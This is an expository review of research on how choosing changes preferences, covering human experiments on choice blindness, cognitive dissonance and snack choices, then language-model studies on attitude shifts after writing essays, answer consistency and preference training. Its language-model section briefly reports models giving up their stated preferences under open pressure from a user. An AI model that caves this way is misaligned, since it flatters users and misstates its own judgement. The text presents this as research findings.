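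A second experiment tested whether people simply grow fond of a face they have held and looked at. The experimenter openly gave 20 participants a face to look at for ten seconds. They repeated their original choice 78 per cent of the time when given the face they had rejected, and 88 per cent when given the face they had chosen. For another 20 participants, who went through the card trick, the figures were 62 and 83 per cent. The 10-point difference in the first group could easily be due to chance, but with so few people it could also be real. Looking longer may explain some of the effect, though probably not all of it.

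The man's new liking for Beth does not rest on any earlier preference for her, which makes this a better test than most. But Beth's face still has whatever attractions it had before. He also thinks he has learned something about himself, that he picked Beth. This is false, but he has no reason to doubt it, so his choice may not count as self-reinforcing. An intellectualist can say that the man's preference follows his judgement and that the experimenter has misled him.

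The result is harder to reconcile with William King's view that people come to like things by electing them. The man elected Anna. King might reply that the man elected Beth a moment later, when he accepted her photograph and began to defend it. That is possible, but the man thought he was only reporting a choice he had already made.

### Blind choices

In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues, participants made *blind choices* between holiday destinations they could not see. They came to like a destination slightly more if they believed they had picked it, but not if they knew a computer had picked it. They also pressed a button to indicate the computer's choice, so pressing a button for a destination is evidently not enough to make people like it more. Johansson and colleagues conclude from the two kinds of experiment that preferences follow the *belief* that one has made a certain choice.

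The blind-choice effect doesn't always appear. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* (2017) reports no significant change in 44 people who chose blindly between pictures of landscapes.

Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, tried similar methods with four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys. The children chose between objects without knowing what the objects were. The monkeys seemed to choose for themselves, but the experimenter had already decided which object they would get. According to Sharot and colleagues, preferences changed in both cases, but did not change when an experimenter openly made the choice. If so, the effect doesn't require an adult's ability to give reasons. But Izuma and Murayama think other shortcomings of the experiments make the findings hard to interpret.

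### Three years later

A change in liking that fades within an hour is unlikely to sustain a preference, and early studies disagreed about how long such changes last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one study in which the gap between people's ratings of chosen and rejected books lasted at least 30 minutes after the choice. In another, on jobs, people seemed to regret their choice after 4 minutes, favoured it after 15, and showed no change in liking after 90.

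Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, tested preferences over a much longer period. Participants rated 80 holiday destinations, chose between pairs of them, rated them again, and rated them once more two and a half to three years later. These were ordinary choices between visible options, although Johansson and colleagues describe them as blind. When participants had chosen between two places they originally rated equally, they still rated the chosen place higher years later than they had at first. Participants for whom a computer had chosen showed no such change.

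To try to allow for people's existing preferences, the researchers asked the computer group at the end to choose between the same pairs. These people's ratings had already moved somewhat towards the places they later picked, but the shift right after the choice was larger among those who had chosen for themselves. Only 18 of the original 39 participants, nine from each group, came back after three years, so the three-year result is much less secure than this immediate one.

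Sharot and colleagues also suggest that participants may have been repeating their last rating, whether or not they consciously remembered it. A choice might then have a lasting effect only if people state their new preference soon afterwards. The holidays were also imaginary, and a person who has been to Greece has better evidence about it than the fact that she once picked it. The researchers cite a study of business school graduates which suggests that experience of the chosen option reduces its extra appeal, while the rejected option stays less attractive.

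The preferences that choice blindness produces may not last as long. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) reports that people in Singapore also missed most switches, but that their ratings showed no effect two weeks later.

### Do people need to remember choosing?

Choosing a thing may make people like it more even if they forget the choice, so the extra liking may not depend on believing they chose it. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested this with 12 amnesic patients, who quickly forgot new information once distracted, and 12 people of similar age. Participants ranked 15 art prints, chose which of two pairs of prints they would rather hang at home, and ranked the prints again. The gap between chosen and rejected prints grew by 2.33 places among the patients and by 1.98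 among the others. When then asked which prints they had chosen, the patients did no better than guessing (44 per cent correct), while the others were right 91 per cent of the time.

Lieberman and colleagues concluded that a changed preference can outlast any conscious memory of the choice that caused it. They acknowledged that the preference may have changed at the moment of choosing, when even the patients still knew what they were doing.

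But this study came before Chen and Risen's criticism and has the flaw they identified. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, repeated the test with a control condition in which participants chose after giving both ratings. Their 12 patients had milder memory problems. For choices the patients had forgotten, the ratings spread apart, but no more than in the control condition. Choosing made a difference only for remembered choices, in both patients and healthy participants.

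This is good reason to doubt the original finding, but it doesn't prove that memory causes the change. People may pay more attention to some choices, and so both remember those choices better and change their ratings more. The memory test also came last, so a participant who now preferred Greece to Thailand could have guessed from that preference that she had chosen Greece. Chammat and colleagues tried to prevent this by counting a choice as remembered only if participants were right about both places, but someone who guessed this way would be right about both.

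### Three explanations

According to Festinger's dissonance theory, the man holding Beth's photograph would be uncomfortable because he apparently turned down the more attractive Anna, so he would find more to like in Beth. Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory* explains his liking for Beth without any discomfort. Bem proposed that people infer their own attitudes much as they infer other people's, by observing behavior. In Bem's account, the man believes he picked Beth and concludes that she must be his type.

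A third possibility is that he persuades himself while explaining. When the experimenter asks why he chose Beth, he has to look for something good about her face, and he may find it. Leibniz thought that people come to like what they once disliked by dwelling on its good qualities, and the experimenter's question makes him dwell on Beth's.

| Explanation | Must he feel discomfort? | Must he believe he chose Beth? | Must he think up reasons? |
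|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing dissonance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-perception | No | Yes | No |
| Self-persuasion | No | No | Yes |

Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception, mainly because people's pupils showed no sign of surprise or strain when they missed a switch. Pupils responded to missed switches as they did to ordinary choices, so a missed switch seems to cause no more discomfort than an ordinary choice. But dissonance theory holds that ordinary choices can cause discomfort too, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

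The card trick can't separate self-perception from self-persuasion, because participants believed they had chosen Beth and also explained why. The people who only looked at the rejected face for ten seconds did neither. Separating the two would require a group who know they rejected Beth but have to list her good points anyway. If they came to like her just as much, believing they had chosen her wouldn't be necessary for the effect.

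The blind choices offer a little evidence that people don't need to explain a choice aloud for their preferences to change. Nobody asked the participants to justify picking Greece, and their ratings still rose. The effect was much smaller than with the faces, as one would expect if explaining adds something, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differed in many other ways.

Self-perception would also allow preferences to drift. Johansson and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose the option they like less by chance. A woman who slightly prefers one café may happen to go to another, take this as evidence that she likes it, and come to prefer it and go there again.

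### Essays in favour of higher fees

Psychologists have also studied these explanations by having people argue against their own views. In the *induced-compliance* design, students who oppose higher tuition fees write essays in favour of them. Some are told they can refuse, and others are told to write. Dissonance researchers long expected the first group to change their minds more, because students who had no choice can blame the experimenter for the essay. Self-perception theory makes a similar prediction, because an essay written on instruction is weak evidence of its author's opinions. If students persuade themselves by thinking up arguments, both groups should change about equally.

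Vaidis and Sleegers led a test of this design in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and analysed data from 3,822 of them. A control group, also free to refuse, proposed other topics for the university to look into. Nearly all the laboratories asked about fees, and most had also asked the students for their opinion at least a week earlier. The first three rows of the table use scales from 1 to 9, and the last row uses a scale from 1 to 5.

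| | Essay for the policy, free to refuse | Essay for the policy, told to write | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Rise in support since the earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who argued for the policy came to oppose it slightly less than the control group did, but being free to refuse made no difference (*d* = −0.03, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The researchers had based their design on a 1983 experiment with ten people in each group, which found a very large effect of choice (*d* = 2.40).

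This pattern fits self-persuasion best. In the Association for Psychological Science article *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers nevertheless says that the effect of writing the essay tends to support dissonance theory's core idea of inconsistency. The students who argued against their own views did feel more conflicted, which neither self-perception nor self-persuasion requires. But among those who were free to refuse, the ones who felt most conflicted ended up least favourable to the policy. If discomfort drove the change, one would expect the opposite, unless the students who changed their minds had resolved their discomfort before they reported it.

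### The dispute over the replication

Critics replied that the experiment had not really taken away anyone's choice. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones noted that students told to write rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they might have felt responsible for their essays too. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer that low-choice groups in nine earlier studies reported even more freedom, and the researchers still took the results to support the theory.

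Pauer, Linne and Erb's *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalysed the data, sorting students by how free they said they had felt. Among those who argued for the policy, only students who felt very free moved towards it. Dissonance theory predicts this, but the experimenters had not randomly assigned how free students felt. Sleegers and colleagues point out that students with strong views may feel less free when they write against them and may also be harder to persuade. In the control group, students who felt freer moved away from the policy, and it is unclear how dissonance theory would explain that.

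Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that the pandemic, the length of the essays, or a short task that students did first might have hidden the effect. The replicators replied that if a short task can remove the effect, dissonance should hardly ever occur in daily life, because people have nearly always just been doing something else.

Sleegers and colleagues also reviewed the earlier studies on the other side. Half of the samples averaged fewer than 14 people per group, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. A large, careful study that finds no effect should count for more than many small studies like these, especially if researchers tended not to publish their failures. Sleegers and colleagues add that they tested one experimental design and did not set out to disprove dissonance theory. Their result doesn't undermine the corrected free-choice experiments,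 because people in those experiments choose between two things they might like and don't have to argue for anything.

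## Repeated choices between snacks: how values shift within one session

In most free-choice experiments, people choose between the same two things only once. If choosing something makes a person value it more, her values should shift step by step over a long run of choices among the same things. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues looked for such shifts in data from an earlier experiment with snacks (*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, 2024).

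Thirty people first stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to $3. Then, in a brain scanner, they made 210 choices between two snacks, in three seven-minute runs. Each snack came up seven times, and 60 of the pairs came up twice. Participants knew they would get to eat the snack they had chosen on one random trial, so they had a reason to choose what they wanted.

The 30 participants chose the snack they had priced higher only 64 per cent of the time. When a pair came up a second time, they were more likely to repeat their choice if only a few trials had passed. Researchers usually attribute mismatches between prices and choices to random error in recalling how good each snack is, but errors that arose independently on each trial would not produce this pattern. For 26 of the 30 participants, Zylberberg and colleagues could predict a choice better from the person's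 other choices than from the prices that person had stated.

### Eighteen cents up, eighteen cents down

To measure how values moved, Zylberberg and colleagues wrote an algorithm called *Reval*. It works as follows:

1. Start each snack at the price the person gave it.
2. Go through her choices in order. After each one, add a fixed amount δ to the value of the chosen snack and subtract δ from the value of the rejected one.
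3. Use the updated values to predict the next choice in which either snack appears.
4. Repeat this with different values of δ, and keep the one that predicts her choices best.

The best δ was positive for every participant and averaged $0.18. Zylberberg and colleagues also ran Reval on artificial choices they generated from fixed prices. The best δ for those choices was close to zero, so the algorithm doesn't find a shift when prices stay fixed.

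Suppose a woman prices pretzels and chocolate at $1.50 each, and then picks the pretzels. Reval moves the pretzels to $1.68 and the chocolate to $1.32, a lead of $0.36. A logistic curve turns this lead into odds:

odds of choosing the pretzels = *e*^(β × lead)

Here β is how strongly her choices respond to value, which varies from person to person. If β is 2 per dollar, a figure chosen only for illustration, her odds of choosing the pretzels over the chocolate next time rise from even to *e*^0.72, or about 2 to 1, which raises her chance of choosing them from 50 to 67 per cent. She now values the pretzels only $0.18 more than crisps that she had also priced at $1.50, so her chance of choosing the pretzels over the crisps is 59 per cent.

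The updated values also predicted how long people took to choose better than the original prices did, even though Zylberberg and colleagues had used only the choices to find δ. So Reval's updated values seem to reflect, at least partly, how much people wanted each snack at the time.

In a version of Reval where the two snacks' values could change by different amounts, the chosen snack usually gained more value than the rejected one lost. In Brehm's experiment, much of the change came from lower ratings of the rejected product.

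### Running the choices backwards

Chen and Risen's objection to the older experiments could apply here too. If the woman had underpriced the pretzels at the start, Reval would raise their value each time she chose them and predict her choices better, even though how much she liked them had never changed.

Zylberberg and colleagues tested this by running Reval from the last choice to the first. If people's values were fixed, the order shouldn't matter. But Reval fitted the choices better in the order people had made them. The same was true of a second set of snack choices, which Folke and colleagues had collected. In a third experiment, the order made no significant difference. Participants had switched every 40 trials between picking the snack they liked more and picking the one they liked less. Zylberberg and colleagues suspect that the switching interfered, but say they don't know.

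Reval still did better than the stated prices when it was run backwards, even though it then started at the last trial with prices people had stated before the first. One possible reason is that a woman who chooses pretzels on trial 100 probably wanted something salty on trial 99 as well as on trial 101. Errors in the original prices could also have contributed, as Zylberberg and colleagues acknowledge.

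The comparison is good evidence that values changed during the session, but it doesn't help determine what changed them, because forward Reval should also do better if each choice really added 18 cents.

### A frame of mind that outlasts the choice

Zylberberg and colleagues think people work out what a snack is worth to them while they are deciding, and that the answer depends on what they currently want and notice, which they call a person's *mindset*. Seeing French fries may remind someone that she craves salt, and the craving may then last for many choices. She picks pretzels over chocolate, and five trials later she picks them again. Her first choice predicts the second, but in their view the craving explains both, and choosing the pretzels didn't make them more valuable to her.

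They built a model to see whether this could produce the results. It adapts the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions. In the standard version, a person repeatedly takes noisy samples of how much better one snack seems than the other. She adds them up and chooses a snack when the total reaches the threshold for it. The average rate at which the total moves, called the drift, depends on the difference in value between the snacks. When their values are close, the drift is slow, so she takes longer and noise has more influence on her choice.

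The standard model treats the noise in each sample as independent of the noise in the last. Zylberberg and colleagues changed the model so that each new sample of a snack's value stays near the previous one. When a snack comes up again in a later trial, sampling resumes from where it stopped. The correlation between samples weakens as the person keeps sampling, and was down to about 0.11 after one second of sampling.

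Nothing in this model raises a snack's value because someone chose it. Yet when Zylberberg and colleagues used it to simulate their participants and ran Reval on the simulated choices, the best δ was again positive for everyone and about as large as in the real data. The simulated choices also showed the same advantage of forward over backward Reval. This happens because people in the model tend to choose pretzels when their samples of the pretzels' value happen to be high. The next time pretzels appear, sampling starts from that high value, so they are likely to choose them again.

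This shows that the 18 cents need not be an effect of choosing, though they still could be. A reviewer of the paper suggested that when a person has often chosen a snack, her deliberation might begin partway to the threshold for choosing it again, in which case earlier choices would be causes after all. Zylberberg and colleagues accept that such a model might also explain the data, and they describe their own model as a proof of principle.

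Their model also lets the value of each snack vary independently, although by their own explanation a craving for salt should raise the values of pretzels and crisps together. One could check whether people who have just picked pretzels over chocolate become more likely to pick crisps over a biscuit.

Independent evidence suggests that people construct values as they decide. The snack data came from Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019), *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, which found that the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, was more active the longer people took to choose a snack. In a second experiment, amnesic patients with damage to this area chose between snacks much more slowly than healthy people and somewhat less consistently, but had no such trouble judging whether a cloud of dots was more blue or more yellow. If people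 simply looked up a stored value for each snack, it is hard to see why choosing between familiar snacks would be so difficult for these patients.

### New considerations during a hard choice

Values could change during deliberation for reasons other than mood. In *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, published in March 2026, Lee and Pezzulo suggest that a hard choice makes people think about more of what they know. Suppose a man rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both are tasty. Taste doesn't help him choose between them, so he considers which is healthier and takes the orange. He is still thinking about health when he rates the two again, so he now rates the orange higher.

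If this is what happens, it is no problem for intellectualism. The orange was always healthier, and the man's preference changed because he took this into account. He chose the orange and then rated it higher for the same reason.

Lee and Pezzulo compared three drift-diffusion models, using ratings and choices from 457 people who had judged snacks on pleasure, nutrition and overall value. The simplest model adds up evidence about overall value. The second adds up evidence about pleasure and nutrition separately, and the third also lets one of these enter later than the other. All three produced more spreading of alternatives in hard choices than in easy ones, as in the real data. Only the second and third models also reproduced the greater spread in ratings when the snacks have different strengths, like the chocolate and the orange.

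The models greatly overstated the effect. In hard choices, people's ratings spread apart by 0.08 on average, while the simulated values spread by 0.23 to 0.31. Part of the simulated spread was also inevitable, because Lee and Pezzulo calculated each final difference in value from the evidence at the moment of choice. A simulated person can't choose the orange until the evidence favours it, so two snacks that started with equal values had to end with different ones. The models therefore show clearly how deliberation could change values, but they provide little evidence that people's later ratings come from this process.

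Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, proposed that values shift because people don't like to commit to a choice they aren't confident about. When two options seem close, people keep reassessing them until one is clearly ahead. On this account, the change in value helps them decide, and they may be "choosing what they have come to like".

In a study testing this idea against Festinger's theory, 65 people rated 108 sweet snacks, chose between pairs of them and rated the snacks again. They also reported how certain they were of each rating and how confident they were in each choice.

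| | If people reduce dissonance after choosing | If people refine values while choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings spread more when confidence in the choice is | Low | High | High |
| Ratings spread more when certainty about the first ratings is | High | Low | Low |

The results match the second column, but both rows have weaknesses. People reported their confidence after choosing, so someone who had quickly talked herself into her choice would also have felt confident. Lee and Daunizeau derived the dissonance prediction about certainty themselves and say that nobody had stated it before. Uncertain ratings are probably also noisier, which could make them spread without any real change. In a comparison group that chose only after rating everything twice, the link with certainty was not significantly weaker (*p* = 0.096).

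Deliberation can't explain all of the change either. In the blind-choice experiment with holiday destinations, participants had nothing to deliberate about, and their ratings still shifted by about 0.07 points. Lee and Daunizeau compare this with two similar experiments where people could see the destinations. Ratings spread by 0.38 when people chose after the first rating and before the second, and by 0.11 when they chose after both. The difference is 0.27, so on these rough figures an ordinary choice has about four times the effect of a blind one, and most of the change would come from weighing the options. Other researchers have reduced the change by stimulating parts of the brain *after* the choice. Lee and Daunizeau reply that the stimulation may have disturbed values that people had already revised, which is possible, but they accept that values may change both during deliberation and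 after the choice.

### Lock-in or drift

Whether a choice causes a shift in value or only accompanies one makes a large difference in the long run. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) simulates a drinker whose choices do cause shifts. The drinker starts with no preference and chooses repeatedly between two kinds of beer that taste alike but have different branding. After each choice, the drinker's preferences move towards the features of the chosen beer. Over 10,000 choices, a few chance picks at the beginning develop into a strong preference for one kind.

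The woman with the pretzels can illustrate both possibilities. In the first, each choice permanently adds $0.18 to the value of the snack she picks and takes $0.18 from the value of the other, with β = 2 as before. In the second, her choices change nothing. She is either in a salty mood, when she picks pretzels 85 per cent of the time, or in a sweet mood, when she picks them 15 per cent of the time. Her mood has a 15 per cent chance of switching between one choice and the next.

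| Chance that she makes the same choice as the first time | Permanent feedback | Changing moods |
|---|---|---|
| Second choice | 67% | 67% |
| Third choice | 71% | 62% |
| Fourth choice | 74% | 58% |
| Fifth choice | 76% | 56% |

Permanent feedback and changing moods are indistinguishable on the second choice. After that, permanent feedback makes her more and more likely to stay with whatever she happened to pick first. With changing moods, her first choice matters less and less, and she favours pretzels for a while and then chocolate.

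In the real experiment, people became *less* likely to repeat a choice as the gap grew, as in the last column. Permanent feedback can't explain this by the other pairs that came up in between. If the pretzels and the chocolate were each paired with one other $1.50 snack before being paired with each other again, the first model would still predict about a 69 per cent chance of a repeat. So over a session of about twenty minutes, the data fit drift better than lock-in.

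Feedback that wears off is still possible. If choosing pretzels made a person like them more, but only for a few minutes, she would also repeat her choice less often as time passed. To separate this from a change of mood, an experimenter could use snacks to repeat the lottery test in which Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no effect. The experimenter would pair the pretzels at random with a much worse or a much better snack, so that chance decides whether she picks them.

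Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, found more direct evidence that the shift fades. They had people rate both snacks on a 100-point scale before, during and after choosing between them. After giving the ratings during the choice, some participants clicked on the snack they wanted. For others, those ratings counted as the choice.

| Growth in the chosen snack's lead since the first rating | Rated both, then clicked on one | Ratings counted as the choice |
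|---|---|---|
| While choosing | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| In the final ratings | 2.1 | 2.2 |

By the final ratings, taken right after the last choice, the gap had lost about half of its growth in the first group and two thirds in the second. People whose ratings counted as their choice may have exaggerated the gap to make sure the right snack won, but the others had no need to. Lee and Holyoak admit that participants might have decided first and then moved the sliders to match. Even so, the gap shrank soon afterwards, which would be unexpected if each choice had widened it permanently.

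For a choice to lock itself in, its effect has to build up faster than it wears off, just as a habit in Becker and Murphy's model has to replace the stock that decays. Reval has no decay, so its 18 cents are best read as an average over one short session, and applying that figure to a year of snacks would give unrealistic prices.

The drift in these data is also milder than full value drift. In Zylberberg and colleagues' model, each snack's value fluctuates around a baseline, the price the person first gave it, and keeps being pulled back toward it. Someone whose values behaved this way might change preferences within fifteen minutes but would have much the same values a year later. Those values would change permanently only if something shifted the baseline. Lee and Pezzulo's account allows for such a shift, since someone who considers health while choosing an orange may think of it more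 readily from then on.

Evidence from longer periods is harder to interpret. Hornsby and Love cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers who became more likely to repeat a purchase the more often they had already repeated it. This looks like lock-in, and Hornsby and Love take it as a sign that choices reinforce themselves. But many shoppers who have bought the same coffee twenty times in a row liked it best from the start, and all of them have had twenty chances to find out how it tastes. The people in the scanner ate nothing between their choices. If they had eaten the pretzels each time they chose them, they would probably have wanted something else fairly soon.

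## Language models: attitudes after a choice and preferences produced by training

Researchers can delete a language model's choice from the conversation before asking again, which removes the only record of it. They can't make a human participant forget what she chose a minute ago.

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time calculating how probable every possible next piece is. The calculation depends on the text available to it, called the *context window*, which includes the model's own earlier answers. It also depends on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers that developers set during training and that normally stay fixed during a conversation. A choice in the context window can therefore affect later answers, but only until the conversation ends. Developers can also train a model on choices, which changes its weights and affects every later conversation.

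*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, uses "preference" to mean the way a model divides probability among equally valid answers in a given context. A model can have preferences in this sense without wanting anything.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates how much a choice within a conversation depends on the text. Researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten options. Nothing in the text recorded a choice, and the models' later answers about it were spread across all ten. When a model was allowed to pick an option and the researchers wrote its pick into the conversation, later answers matched it about 99 per cent of the time. However, repeating a recorded choice does not show that a model rates the chosen option more highly.

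### An essay about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested ratings with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They adapted the experiment in which people write essays against their own views:

1. They asked for an essay of about 600 words arguing that Vladimir Putin is a good or a bad leader. GPT-4o could "freely choose" which, but they said they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other.
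2. They announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin.
3. They asked for ratings from 1 to 7 of his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. Each question went into a separate branch of the conversation, so no rating could influence another.

The first study had 150 conversations, 50 each with a pro-Putin essay, an anti-Putin essay, and a control essay on the normal distribution. Lehr and colleagues combined the ratings into a score where 0 is the average across all conversations and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The average score was 1.04 after pro-Putin essays, 0.00 after control essays, and −1.03 after anti-Putin essays.

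The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of them, the researchers left out the choice and insisted on a particular essay. They preregistered both studies, though by then they had collected, but not analysed, the data for the first.

| Average rating of Putin | Told which essay to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| After an essay for Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
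| After a control essay | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| After an essay against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Compared with the control essays, ratings moved by 0.95 and 0.81 without a choice, and by 1.24 and 1.09 with an apparent choice. So most of the shift happened without any choice, and the apparent choice made it about a third larger. The increase was statistically significant in both directions (*p* < 0.001 for Putin and *p* = 0.005 against).

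The gap between the two kinds of essay was *d* = 4.18 with a choice and 3.23 without, far larger than in experiments on people. But *d* is also larger when individual results vary less. A group of people includes some who admire Putin and some who loathe him, whereas these conversations all came from one model, so their results should vary less.

### Context, imitation or consistency

The simplest explanation for the shift in ratings is that the essay is still in the context window, where praise for Putin makes further praise more probable, whoever wrote it. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times. Ratings moved towards the essay's view both when GPT-4o wrote the essay and when the researchers supplied it.

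That accounts for most of the shift, but Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choice and no choice, so their experiments don't explain the extra third. They argue that small, arbitrary changes in wording can greatly alter a model's output, which is a fair worry here because the two sets of instructions differ in more than whether they offer a choice. One includes the words "I insist", while the other is polite and includes the reason the researchers need the essay. Researchers would have to try many wordings of each to show that choice makes the difference.

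Better essays could also have produced the extra shift, so Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and favourability. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), they also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

Lehr and colleagues think GPT-4o is most likely imitating a human tendency it learned from human writing. They say their results do not indicate consciousness or free will. But when 39 laboratories ran the essay experiment on people, being free to refuse made no difference to the participants' attitudes. If GPT-4o was imitating people, it may have been imitating them as psychology textbooks describe them. Its training text presumably includes many accounts of the classic experiments and their expected results, and it was offered the choice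 in the wording those experiments typically use.

However, imitating people doesn't automatically produce the effect. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used a language model to simulate people in Brehm's experiment and two other classic ones. The simplest simulated people, who had no psychological theory built in, showed no attitude change.

Finally, the model may have a process that keeps its answers consistent with what it has already said. This would be the closest parallel to a self-reinforcing choice. To detect it, researchers have to test whether an earlier answer has more influence when it is the model's own.

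### Hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. The model chose which of two latitudes was correct for a city, received either no advice or advice supposedly from another model, and then gave a final answer. In half of the conditions, they hid the model's first answer by replacing it with "xx".

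| Whose answer the first one was said to be | Changed the answer when it was visible | Changed the answer when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Another model's | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

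In an easier task, the researchers replaced Gemma's correct first answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, so it was not just copying.

This is better evidence of a consistency process than the Putin essays, and it counts against the idea that authorship never matters. The model's own answer should contain little that the model couldn't work out again from the same knowledge. Another model's answer might contain new information, yet it had no such effect. However, people seldom contradict themselves from one line to the next, so the consistency may arise because the model imitates human conversations.

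The answers were also about geography, and a model that becomes more confident about a city's latitude has not come to value anything more. The extra persistence depended on the answer being visible, but if a choice had really changed a preference, the change should remain after the record of the choice is deleted.

Models can also easily abandon a choice that is still visible to them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice-blindness experiment to fifteen models. Each model chose the better of two answers, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. When the first choice appeared without the model's reasons for it, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, though six models still nearly always objected. Models gave in more often when their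 first preference was weak. Under open pressure to change their minds, most models gave up their stated preference in about nine cases out of ten.

GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. In October 2026, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* tested models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4 families as the frontier. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the essay-choice comparison on models of that generation, so it is unclear whether they show the same effect.

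It is also unclear whether the ratings would affect anything else the model does. GPT-4o might rate Putin more highly and still write the same news summary about him. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences measured with standard tests did not consistently predict how models behaved in games about shared resources.

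### How preference training works

Preference training changes the weights. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to build a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r* such that:

probability that people pick A over B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88 per cent. Developers then adjust the language model's weights so that it produces higher-scoring answers.

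The picks are less reliable than this formula suggests. Wu asked 50 people to compare answers and sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had picked it. The participants missed 91 per cent of the switches. Training would still reinforce the answer they originally picked, even if they would now defend the other one.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It starts from pairs of answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

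log(*p*(chosen) / *p*₀(chosen)) − log(*p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected))

Here *p* is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability before training. Suppose a model at first gives "grapefruit" and "bolt cutter" a probability of 25 per cent each. If training raises grapefruit to 88 per cent and lowers bolt cutter to 4 per cent, the quantity rises from 0 to about 3.1. The formula only requires someone to label grapefruit "chosen", even if it is no better than bolt cutter.

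### An internal measure of being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) investigated whether such training changes anything besides what a model picks. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and first looked for an internal signal of how well the model was doing.

Jiang and colleagues had another model write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. If the rule is to include a dash, for example, a player that has worked this out might write, "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." They ran these conversations through Qwen and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally at each piece of text. They subtracted the average activations before the dash from those after it, then averaged the differences over all the conversations. The result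 is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call the *value axis*. They then measure how closely the activations at any point align with this direction.

The measure also worked outside the game. On competition mathematics problems, it was higher when Qwen called its own answer correct, and it fell just before Qwen wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. When Jiang and colleagues pushed the activations along the axis, Qwen backtracked less.

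They then used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick a particular word over three or four random others. They tested each copy on 160 new lists. They also trained ten copies to avoid a word.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Copy picked its preferred word | 27% | 88% |
| Measure was highest for the preferred word | 21% | 36.2% |
| Measure was lowest for the avoided word | 21.9% | 27.3% |

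Although the training did not target the measure, it shifted towards the preferred word in 44 of the 50 copies. The measure also rose when the words occurred in ordinary sentences, about 25 times as much for a copy's preferred word as for the other 49 words, which served as controls. Copies that had to use their preferred word in a computer program's names wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as Qwen did when the researchers pushed it along the axis. Control words had no such effect, and avoided words had the opposite effect.

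The name "value axis" could mislead, because Jiang and colleagues conclude that the measure tracks the model's confidence in the course it is taking, not how desirable the word is. In ten copies they examined further, it rose from 24.1 to 35.9 per cent when the preferred word appeared as the model's own answer, but only from 19.3 to 20.2 per cent when the word appeared in the user's list. A second direction, found by comparing whole paragraphs from before and after the first +1, rose in both places. Pushing the listed word along this direction also made Qwen more likely to pick it, so the second direction is closer to a measure of how good an option is. Neither direction is evidence that Qwen feels anything or cares about grapefruit.

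### What did the reinforcing

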